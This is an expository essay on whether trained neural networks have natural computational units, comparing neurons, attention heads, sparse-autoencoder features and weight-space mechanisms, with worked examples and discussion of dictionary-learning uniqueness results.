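# Whether trained neural networks have natural computational units

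## What it would mean for a network to have natural units

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. A language model, for example, takes in text coded as numbers and returns a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. The network does this in a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix (a table of fixed numbers), and most layers then apply a nonlinearity, a simple function whose graph is not a straight line. A common one, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. Without nonlinearities, a stack of layers could be replaced by a single matrix.

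The numbers in the matrices are the network's weights, or parameters. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it turns a particular input into an output. A neuron is one entry in a layer's list of activations. Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, also contain attention heads, which carry information from one place in the text to another.

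People choose a network's layout and training procedure, but training sets its weights, so the finished network comes with no list of working parts. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain how such a network computes its answers. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe reverse engineering as one main approach, in which researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and then test it. They ask how best to carve a network "at its joints".

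Choosing the wrong units undermines any analysis built on them. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) points out that studying neurons one at a time reveals little if the network stores its information along directions that do not line up with neurons. It adds that even unsupervised methods, which are attractive because they assume little, assume something about which pieces are worth studying.

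Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several things that seem unrelated. A common explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in activation space (the space with one axis per neuron). In superposition these directions overlap, so each neuron takes part in many features. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class superposition as a hypothesis for large language models, and they cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

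### The question, and how strong an answer could be

A decomposition divides a network's weights or activations into parts that an analyst intends to study separately. Natural units are parts determined by how the network computes, so any competent analyst should find them, regardless of method or purpose. Do trained networks have natural units, or do the analyst's choices determine the parts in every decomposition?

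Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give the most usable definition of natural units in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (no other set would do as well), complete (it leaves out nothing that matters) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). A set can be complete without being atomic. In their example, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A list of six units, one for each colour and one for each shape, is complete, and so is a list of nine, one for each coloured shape. The longer list is not atomic, because "blue square" divides into "blue" and "square". But it describes each coloured shape with one unit instead of two, so an analyst who wants as few active units as possible will prefer it. Leask and colleagues' experiments count against sparse autoencoders, a popular method of finding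 canonical units, and they are uncertain whether such units exist at all.

People who argue about natural units often defend claims of quite different strength. The weakest, which hardly anyone disputes, is that some decompositions are better than others. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that without a demand for simplicity, treating the whole network as a single part would count as a complete decomposition.

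A stronger claim is that one decomposition is best for a stated criterion. A set of criteria is called identifiable if it admits exactly one answer, which can sometimes be proved mathematically. Zheng, Riccietti and Gribonval (2021) give conditions under which a matrix factors into two sparse matrices (matrices that are mostly zeros) in only one way, apart from reordering and rescaling. For networks, the criterion usually combines several requirements. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, want parts that add up to the original weights, that are simple, and of which few are in use at a time. They acknowledge in a footnote that these properties can trade off, so in practice they choose how heavily to penalise falling short on each one, and the best decomposition is the one with the lowest total penalty under those settings.

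The strongest claim, and the only one that amounts to natural units, is that one decomposition is best whatever the analyst wants. This claim would gain support if several reasonable criteria, chosen for different reasons, all picked out the same parts. Proving that a decomposition is unique under one criterion does not establish it. Bushnaq and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, describe parts that meet all their criteria as strong candidates for the network's "ground truth" mechanisms, but add that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. Barez and colleagues leave open whether researchers should expect a unique mechanistic description or accept several valid ones.

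### One matrix, split two ways

The smallest case that shows the difficulty is the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged. We can split it into rank-one matrices, each of which measures how far the input lies along one direction and writes that amount along a second direction. In this example the two directions are the same.

Build one pair of parts on the directions (1,0) and (0,1), and another pair on (1,1)/√2 and (1,−1)/√2. Both pairs add up to the identity:

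$$
\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}
=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}
=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}
$$

We can call these the axis split and the diagonal split. The diagonal split's parts have entries of ½ and −½ where the identity has zeros, but that alone doesn't make it contrived. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) points out that standard ways of splitting a matrix also allow parts whose entries differ in sign from the original, and that those splits are still meaningful. Rotating the pair of directions through any angle also gives parts that sum to the identity, so there are infinitely many splits.

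For the input (1,0), one part of the axis split returns (1,0) and the other returns zero, so one part produces the whole output. The parts of the diagonal split return (½,½) and (½,−½), and both are needed because their second coordinates have to cancel. The input (0,1) likewise needs one part of the axis split but both parts of the diagonal split. The inputs (1,1)/√2 and (1,−1)/√2 each need only one part of the diagonal split but both parts of the axis split, because each lies along one diagonal direction and has a component along both axes.

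| Inputs | Parts in use, axis split | Parts in use, diagonal split |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0) and (0,1) | 1 | 2 |
| (1,1)/√2 and (1,−1)/√2 | 2 | 1 |
| Spread evenly round a circle | 2 | 2 |

The last row ignores the few inputs that lie exactly on one of the chosen directions. A finer measure doesn't distinguish the splits either. If we add up how strongly an input registers on each of the two parts and average over the whole circle, we get 4/π, about 1.27, for the axis split, the diagonal split and every split in between.

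So the weights alone do not determine the parts. The same four numbers support the axis split, the diagonal split or neither, depending on the inputs that pass through them. Bushnaq and colleagues start from this difficulty in the 2026 paper, where they note that a network's parameters form one long vector with no obvious division into parts. An analyst can force an answer by adding a rule. If the rule requires two parts with a single non-zero entry each, a very simple case of the constraints that Zheng and colleagues study, only the axis split qualifies. But the choice of axes then comes from the rule rather than from the inputs or the matrix.

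Another possible reading of the circle case is that the matrix should not be split at all. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested their method for splitting weights into mechanisms on a toy network that squeezes five input features through two dimensions, with a 2×2 identity matrix in the middle. The method split the identity into two rank-one parts that summed to the original. An explainer on the forum LessWrong, *making sense of parameter space decomposition*, describes this pair as not very meaningful. Both parts are active on every input, so an analyst would group them and get the identity back as one mechanism. On this reading, an "atomic" mechanism does not have to be rank-one.

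What comes after the matrix matters too. Suppose a ReLU follows the identity. ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, which gives the axes a special standing (Barez and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis). It sets negative coordinates to zero, so the axis part that carries a negative coordinate can be removed without changing the output. Averaged over the circle, an input now needs 1 part of the axis split and 1.75 parts of the diagonal split. The two splits are no longer tied, even though the inputs favour no direction. The choice of inputs still has some influence, because on the two diagonal inputs the diagonal split needs only 1 part, while the axis split needs an average of 1.5. An account of "how the network computes" therefore has to cover the matrix together with the operations around it, and it needs some way to tell their contribution from that of the data.

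### Four tests

The simplest check is to run the same method on the same network again from a different random start and compare the parts. On the circle, a search for two rank-one parts could stop at any angle, so two runs could disagree even though both fit perfectly. Agreement between runs is evidence that the criterion, the network and the data together have one answer. It is not evidence that other criteria would give the same answer, and a method biased toward the axes would return the axis split every time, on any data. Disagreement is harder to interpret. There may be many equally good answers, the search may get stuck, or the runs may be dividing one larger unit differently, as they could with the identity matrix, where different sets of pieces add up to the same matrix.

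The parts should also belong to the network and not only to its data. An analyst can check this by keeping the network and changing the inputs, or by keeping the inputs and replacing the trained weights with random ones. Parts that change with every new set of inputs, or that appear just as readily in the random network, describe the data. Parts that pass both checks depend at least partly on what the network learned. A mechanism that the chosen inputs never use cannot show up, so its absence does not count as a failure. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) uses this to save computation, recovering only the mechanisms that handle a selected portion of the data. The parts would fail the first check if the analyst found different parts for the same inputs depending on what other data was included.

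Another test is causal intervention, in which researchers remove or weaken a part (ablation) and see what changes. On the input (1,0), deleting the idle axis part leaves the output unchanged, while deleting either diagonal part ruins it. Bushnaq and colleagues set a strict version of the test in the 2026 paper: an analyst must be able to remove the supposedly idle parts in any combination. Otherwise two parts that cancel each other could pass as idle, because removing both at once changes nothing. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) looks for rotations of a network's activation space that separate it into independent subspaces, and accepts a separation only if it shows a double dissociation: ablating one subspace damages one computation and spares another, and ablating the other subspace does the reverse. A part that passes does separable work in the network,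 but rival decompositions may also pass, so passing does not show that a decomposition is unique. A part that fails is probably an artefact of the description, unless a backup elsewhere in the network took over and hid the damage.

Finally, the parts might recur in other networks trained separately on similar tasks. Barez and colleagues distinguish two forms of this idea, called universality. In the weak form, networks converge on the same algorithms but may encode them differently, while in the strong form their internal representations converge too. Recurrence would suggest that the parts are determined by the task, or by training in general, rather than by chance in one run. Shared data or a shared bias in the method could also produce recurrence, so it matters most for parts already shown to belong to the network. A failure to recur would weaken the case for natural units less than it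 seems to, because two networks may solve the same problem in different ways and each could have its own natural units. It would, however, rule out a common set of units that researchers could learn once and then look for in every network.

### The positions

Researchers have given four main answers. One is that the units are the architecture's neurons and attention heads. Another is that they are features, directions in the activations that represent properties of the input. A third, which *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) takes up, is that they are mechanisms in the weights, each of which the network uses on only some inputs. The last is that no set of units is privileged, and every decomposition reflects the researcher's choices.

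## The view that neurons and attention heads are the units

A trained network comes with a ready-made list of parts, its neurons and attention heads. An analyst who takes these as the units doesn't have to fit anything, and the units reproduce the network exactly because they are the network. Two analysts would also produce the same list, but they would for a random network too. The serious argument for this view is that a network's nonlinearities treat the neurons differently from every other set of directions.

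### What a nonlinearity fixes

Suppose that two layers, with matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, follow one another with no nonlinearity between them. We can rotate the numbers that pass from the first to the second, using a matrix $R$, and undo the rotation in the second layer:

$$
W_2W_1x=(W_2R^{-1})(RW_1)x
$$

The output for each input is unchanged, whichever invertible matrix we choose for $R$. The network's behaviour therefore gives no reason to prefer one set of axes for the intermediate values, and a "neuron" there is just one coordinate in an arbitrary system.

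A nonlinearity removes most of this freedom. Suppose two neurons receive the numbers $a$ and $b$, apply ReLU, and pass the results to a layer that adds them. The output is ReLU(a) + ReLU(b). In a rotated version, the neurons receive $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(b-a)/\sqrt2$, a rotation of 45 degrees, and the next layer undoes the rotation before it adds. Both versions would return $a+b$ without ReLU, but with it the rotated version returns ReLU(a + b). For $a=3$ and $b=-1$, the original gives 3 and the rotated version gives 2. Adjusting the second layer's weights can't fix this, because the original function has creases where $a=0$ and where $b=0$, while the rotated neurons can only produce creases along the diagonals.

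Two kinds of change do survive. We can swap the neurons, provided that we swap the next layer's weights to match. We can also double everything a ReLU neuron receives and halve the weights on its output, because ReLU(2z) = 2 ReLU(z). Any positive factor works, but a negative one does not. If $P$ is a reordering and $D$ a set of positive scale factors, then, leaving out constant offsets,

$$
W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)=(W_2D^{-1}P^{\top})\,\mathrm{ReLU}(PDW_1x)
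$$

No other invertible matrix passes through ReLU in this way. So the neurons are fixed up to their order and scale, which is what makes their axes a privileged basis. (The same symmetries limit what anyone can claim about units in the weights, a matter for a later section.)

The case for attention heads is similar. Each head computes scores for the earlier positions in the text, then applies its own softmax, a nonlinearity that turns the scores into shares adding up to one. Mixing two heads' scores before the softmax would generally change the output.

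All this shows that neurons differ from other directions, but not that each neuron has one job. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write only that the architecture encourages features to line up with the axes, which allows for exceptions.

### An unexpected basis in the residual stream

The argument for treating neurons as units counts against treating the individual coordinates of a transformer's residual stream that way. The stream is a running sum. Each layer reads it through a matrix, computes something, and adds the result back through another matrix. Rotating the stream and adjusting all those matrices to compensate leaves the model's function unchanged, so the coordinates should have no particular meaning on their own. A large feature should spread over all $d$ coordinates, with roughly $1/\sqrt d$ of its size in each.

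In real models, however, some coordinates stand out. Tim Dettmers had reported that a few coordinates in large transformers held values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found the same thing in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had between 20 and 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280. They also measured kurtosis, which describes how often extreme values occur. If features point in random directions, the coordinates should look like draws from a bell curve and have a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they viewed the same activations in a randomly rotated basis.

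To find the cause, they first replaced LayerNorm, a step that rescales the stream and depends slightly on the choice of axes, with a version that doesn't depend on them, but the outliers remained. They also considered rounding error, but rotating the finished model barely changed its loss. Finally, they trained new models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These performed essentially as well as the original, and the kurtosis of the stream dropped to about 3. When all the layers shared one rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates used inside the layers.

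That left Adam, the optimiser, as the most likely cause. Adam scales the update to each weight using that weight's own history, so it treats the coordinates in which the weights are stored as special. Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proven this. Caples, who worked on a follow-up, later explained that a model trained by plain stochastic gradient descent lacks the effect because that optimiser treats all directions alike and a random start is very unlikely to line features up with the axes.

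The outlier coordinates were real and easy to measure, yet models trained without them worked just as well. This suggests that they reflect how training handled the weights more than what the computation required. The case for treating neurons as units is stronger, because rotating them changes the function the network computes.

### Why the view lost ground

This view ran into trouble when researchers looked at what individual neurons respond to. The best-known case, recounted in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, is a neuron in the early image model InceptionV1 that fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In 2023, a project led by Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque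 after all*. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) notes that superposition can undermine explanations in terms of single neurons.

Attention heads pose a different problem because several of them may share one computation. Bushnaq and colleagues studied a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents (a later section explains how). The query and key matrices together determine how much attention each position gives to earlier ones. In the attention layer the team studied most closely, no subcomponent of these matrices was confined to a single head.

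They acknowledge that this is weak evidence on its own, because a subcomponent spans every head in the layer by default, and having some weight in a head doesn't prove that it does anything there. So they tested a particular behaviour, attention to the previous token. Many language models have a "previous-token head", which gives most of its attention to the token (word or word fragment) just before the current one. This model has one too, but other heads in the same layer also attend to the previous token. The researchers traced the behaviour to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, which matter on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent made no distinguishable difference.

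The previous-token head also has more than one function, since only about 60% of its attention goes to the previous token. The same query subcomponent interacts with a second key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation, newlines and some common connecting words, and this pair directs attention to earlier syntactic boundaries. Nearly every head in the layer seems to contribute. Determining where to attend therefore involves many heads, and a single head combines several such functions.

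Heads may still matter after the attention pattern is set. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the information that different heads carry forward from the previous token and found weak signs that the heads read from largely separate subspaces. If that is right, the heads share a rule for where to attend but carry forward different information, and a description that ignored heads would omit this difference.

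### Neurons return

The recent revival of this view concerns neurons more than heads. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, expects researchers to need several tools. He considers the neuron layers already fairly sparse and tractable, but for attention he would use methods that split the weights.

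The neurons are in a transformer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks. Each block expands its input into a long list of neuron activations, applies a nonlinearity, and projects the result back down to the size of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues asked how many of these neurons a model needs for a given task, and whether fewer units would be enough if they came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary.

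Their main test used Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, and four sets of sentences about subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". For each task they scored every unit's influence on this preference using 300 pairs of training examples, kept the highest-scoring units as a circuit, and evaluated it on 40 other pairs. To evaluate a circuit $C$, they let its units run normally and fixed all the others at their average activations. If $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb over the wrong one, then

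$$
\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}
$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit fixed at its average. A perfect circuit scores 1. They also ran the reverse experiment, fixing the circuit and leaving everything else running, which should bring the same ratio down to 0. The sparser basis is the one that reaches these values with fewer units.

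Circuits built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the outputs of the same MLP blocks. The outputs are a linear projection of the activations, so they have no privileged basis like the one ReLU gave the two neurons above. Arora and colleagues offer this as the likely explanation, and it fits well. Earlier studies often used the outputs to compare neurons with SAEs, which put neurons at a disadvantage.

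SAEs were still somewhat sparser when Arora and colleagues scored units with integrated gradients, a standard method that averages a unit's estimated influence over a series of altered activations. The gap closed when they switched to RelP, which replaces the nonlinearities with linear approximations when calculating influence. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. The researchers used the approximation only in the search and ran every final test on the original model. Further tests on the two- and nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models supported the conclusion.

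They also traced how Llama answers questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. The search returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Strengthening or weakening the groups changed the model's top answer in five of six cases. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

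### Natural units or convenient ones?

Neurons are a usable basis for circuits. They need no extra training and, unlike SAEs, leave no reconstruction error. But the main result is that they tie with SAE features, which doesn't show that neurons are the network's natural units. The outcome also depended on how the researchers searched for circuits. Failing to find a small circuit doesn't prove that none exists, so an improved search might shrink the SAE circuits too. The hundredfold gap between activations and outputs is better evidence, because it reflects a difference in the network's own operations.

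The neurons in a sparse circuit also need not be specialized. Two hundred neurons might handle verb agreement while each of them takes part in dozens of unrelated tasks. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, partly addressed this problem by searching for groups of neurons that recur across ten million prompts. They counted a group as explaining a layer's contribution if removing the group changed the prediction substantially but removing nearly all the layer's other neurons did not. On 10.3% of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons explained at least one layer's contribution, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The remaining prompts may involve computations that aren't sparse in neurons, or the search may have missed the relevant groups. The search covered only the last position in each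 prompt, and its results were sensitive to the data and to a setting for group size.

One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model favour words that begin with a vowel after "an". Those layers contain 86,016 neurons, but keeping only these six, plus four that are active on many prompts, largely preserved the prediction. Removing any one of the six did almost nothing, even though one of them could produce most of the effect alone. For this behaviour, the group looks like a better candidate for a unit than the single neuron. But in a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one particular neuron wrecked the prediction. Shilov and colleagues suggest that some groups may be circuits with successive steps, while others repeatedly reinforce one or two shared directions. In the second case, the direction might be the more natural unit.

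Cammarata, now at Goodfire, makes a much bolder claim. In an essay of October 2026, he argues that most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons responding to related cases of one idea. The cat-and-car neuron, he says, detects pointed, V-shaped contours. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. In a sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons, he estimates that about 70% have one main meaning. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, cautions that the earlier figure of 1.7% and the new figure of 90% aren't directly comparable. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. This objection is central because finding a shared description reveals little about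 a neuron if a broad enough one can fit almost any set of inputs.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) offers evidence that relies less on such descriptions. A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that learns to imitate what an MLP block does to its input. Its features can lie along any direction, but in 13 publicly available transcoders, many of them closely matched single neurons. In the later layers of the Gemma 3 models, these neuron-like features accounted for 58% of feature activity in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. Because the transcoders could have learned other directions, convenience alone doesn't explain the match.

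The pattern has limits. Neuron-like features were much rarer in early layers, and they made up only 13% to 25% of activity in transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained with a different recipe. Individual neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when judged by their strongest activations, but clearly harder to interpret across their full range of activations. Some specific concepts had no neuron of their own. When the researchers looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, they found a transcoder feature that fired on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, but almost never found such a neuron. Similarly, Gemma 3 4B represented the colour red using three polysemantic neurons, while the transcoder had features for red that each combined two to four neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents such features.

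## The view that features in the activations are the units

Many researchers responded to polysemantic neurons by continuing to look for units in the activations but no longer assuming that each neuron is one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) start from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that features are overlapping directions in activation space, and look for those directions. The overlap causes little interference as long as few features are active at once. On this view, the directions are the natural units, and researchers can recover them by searching for ways to express activations as sparse combinations of directions.

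In the best-known demonstration, *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) took a transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons and split that layer's activations into 4,096 features. One of these features fires on Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script, and the one that tracks the feature most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers subtracted the feature from the activations, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters.

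Bricken and colleagues left open whether a model is built from such features or the features are just a convenient way to describe it. But they thought similar features in a separately trained model were evidence that the features are real. A later section examines that kind of evidence.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

Let $x$ be the list of activations for one token. The hypothesis is that

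$$
x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i
$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly it is active, and $b$ is a constant offset. With 512 numbers in $x$ and thousands of unknown strengths, there are infinitely many ways to satisfy this. The problem becomes solvable only on the assumption that nearly all the strengths are zero.

An SAE learns the directions and a quick way of estimating the strengths:

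$$
f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big),\qquad \hat x=W_d\,f(x)+b_d
$$

The columns of $W_d$ are the directions, and each entry of $f$ is a latent, which may or may not match a feature of the network. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise, on average over many activations,

$$
\mathcal L=\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)
$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises total activity. The directions have a fixed length of one because training could otherwise reduce the second penalty by shrinking the strengths and stretching the directions. The analyst chooses $\lambda$ and the number of latents. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each input.

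Stronger algorithms for this problem exist, but Bricken and colleagues worried that they might extract features the network itself can't read. An SAE's encoder is one matrix followed by a ReLU, which is roughly what an MLP layer can compute. The SAE's loss doesn't measure what the network later does with its activations, so the Arabic feature's effect on the output is an independent check. Without such a check, a latent might reflect only the text (the next section returns to this with SAEs trained on random networks).

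The features that dictionary learning finds depend on the number of latents. With 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a code that writes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. With 4,096 they found three. One fired more on letters and another more on digits, while the third fired on base64 that encoded ordinary text, which they recognised only after decoding the strings. With 16,384 there were many more. They conjectured that there is an idealised set of "true features" which dictionary learning would return if the dictionary's size were unlimited, and that a smaller dictionary represents roughly the same information with less specific features. Choosing the size would then be much like choosing a resolution, and Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a summary of the work for general readers, calls the size a "knob".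 However, features sometimes merged as well as split from one size to the next, which complicates this picture.

The conjecture can't be right for an unlimited dictionary. An SAE with one direction for every activation vector in the data can reproduce each vector perfectly with a single active latent. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) point out in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that any uniqueness result needs a cap on dictionary size to exclude this trivial answer. So anyone defending the conjecture needs a reason to stop at the dictionary of true features rather than a larger one.

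### When a sparse dictionary is unique

The best theoretical support for the view comes from sparse coding, a field older than language models. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, suppose that each data point is $y=Aa$. The $m$ columns of the matrix $A$ are the true directions, and the code $a$ has at most $k$ non-zero entries. They also require what they call the spark condition:

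$$
Aa_1=Aa_2\ \Rightarrow\ a_1=a_2\qquad\text{whenever } a_1 \text{ and } a_2 \text{ have at most } k \text{ non-zero entries}
$$

With some sets of directions, two different sparse codes never produce the same data point, even when there are far more directions than dimensions.

One of their theorems runs as follows. Take $k<m$ and a matrix $A$ that meets the spark condition. For every possible set of $k$ columns, draw $k+1$ codes that use exactly that set, with random strengths. Then, with probability one, any other matrix $B$ with $m$ columns that reproduces all the data with equally sparse codes satisfies

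$$
A=BPD
$$

where $P$ reorders the columns and $D$ rescales them. The dictionary is unique up to order and scale.

The case $k=2$ shows roughly why. Data built from directions 1 and 2 lies in one plane, and data built from directions 1 and 3 lies in another. Any other dictionary that also uses two directions at a time must reproduce both planes. The planes meet in the line along direction 1, so that dictionary must contain direction 1 too. The argument doesn't depend on what the directions mean or which algorithm found them.

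Others have since loosened the conditions. Garfinkle and Hillar proved that the result holds under limited noise, that many of the true directions can still be recovered when the analyst guesses too large a dictionary, and that the data need not contain every combination of directions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, let the rival dictionary vary in size and sparsity. If the true features occur in rich enough combinations, no well-behaved dictionary of any size can describe the activations exactly with fewer active directions than the true dictionary uses, and one with fewer directions in total must sometimes use at least twice as many at once. They acknowledge that a reader could take so strong a conclusion as evidence against the premise.

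Several of the conditions are doubtful for language models. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) cites a uniqueness result for TopK SAEs that requires zero reconstruction error, which SAEs trained on language models don't achieve. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) found that passing the activations of GPT-2 large through an ordinary SAE raised the model's prediction loss by 2.5%. The noise-tolerant theorems help only if the reconstruction error is small and the sparse description is otherwise right. The error could instead contain features that the dictionary missed, or structure that no short list of directions captures.

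The demand for varied combinations is harder to meet. Features in language often nest, so that text about jazz is always also about music. Peng and colleagues counted 114,762 such parent-child pairs in a single SAE with 131,072 latents. When a child feature $c$ never occurs without its parent $p$, we can write

$$
z_p a_p+z_c a_c=(z_p+\mu z_c)\,a_p+z_c\,(a_c-\mu a_p)
$$

for any $\mu\ge 0$, where $z$ stands for the strengths and $a$ for the directions. Both sides have the same entries active on the same inputs. The data then determines when "jazz" is active, but does not fix its direction.

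The theorem's guarantee also requires $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ samples, which is about 59 trillion for 4,096 directions with only four active at a time. Bricken and colleagues had eight billion, so the theorem doesn't cover their case, though far fewer samples than it requires may be enough. The spark condition is also hard to check. Garfinkle and Hillar note that deciding whether a matrix meets it is NP-hard, so no known method can do this efficiently in general.

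Even a unique best answer helps only if training reaches it. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that standard SAEs recover the true features only when those features are extremely sparse. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that a modified training algorithm recovers them under a particular statistical model. Both results assume that true features exist.

### Small dictionaries leave features out

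Leask and colleagues tested the conjecture on eight SAEs that they trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, and on two public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. To compare dictionaries of different sizes, they invented SAE stitching. An SAE's output is a sum with one term per latent, so it is easy to move a term from a larger SAE into a smaller one's sum. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and the sum now includes it twice, so they call the latent a reconstruction latent.

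Trying every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For GPT-2, they classed a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. They lowered the threshold to 0.4 for Gemma, which suggests that the boundary isn't sharp.

The second-smallest GPT-2 SAE had 1,536 latents, of which 657 were novel relative to the smallest SAE. One of these fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterpart in the smallest SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. Both SAEs had higher error than usual on text where this latent was active, but the smaller SAE's error rose by twice as much. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its overall error by almost 10%.

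Leask and colleagues replaced the smaller SAE's reconstruction latents with those from the larger SAE. This lowered the average number of active latents. The effect on accuracy is less clear, because they report an average improvement in the main analysis but a general worsening in an appendix.

The novel latents count against Bricken and colleagues' idea that a small dictionary covers about the same territory as the ideal one, because they show that the small dictionary leaves gaps. But a defender of the conjecture can accept this and reply that the dictionary was too small.

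### Large dictionaries glue features together

The problem with that reply is the sparsity penalty. Suppose the earlier network, which represents three colours and three shapes, gives each its own unit vector, and that all six vectors are perpendicular. A blue square then produces the activation $x=c_{\text{blue}}+s_{\text{square}}$. An SAE with six simple latents reconstructs it using two of them, each at strength 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. An SAE with nine combined latents reconstructs it using only the one that points along $(c_{\text{blue}}+s_{\text{square}})/\sqrt2$, at strength $\sqrt2$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$.

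Both dictionaries are perfectly accurate, so the loss favours the one with nine latents. A small dictionary has no room for a latent for every combination of values. With four attributes of ten values each, representing each value separately takes 40 latents, while representing each combination takes 10,000. A larger dictionary is therefore more likely to miss the simple features.

This is consistent with the uniqueness theorems, which rule out a sparser exact dictionary only on the assumption that strengths vary independently. If blue has strength $s$ and square has strength $t$, the single combined latent leaves a squared error of at least $(s-t)^2/2$, so the nine-latent dictionary is not exact when the strengths differ. In a network where blueness and squareness are either on or off, the theorems don't apply, and the nine-latent dictionary is both exact and sparser. In intermediate cases,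 a trained SAE may have a small error in exchange for a lower penalty.

To see whether real SAEs combine features in this way, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first SAE's 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE learned to reconstruct each direction from about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents". It split a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It split a latent for rugby into several meta-latents, including ones for sports, references to Ireland and words starting with R.

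These parts weren't arbitrary. When the language model GPT-4o-mini was given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations. Replacing the meta-SAE's directions with their nearest matches from such an SAE and retraining the encoder made the meta-SAE only slightly worse.

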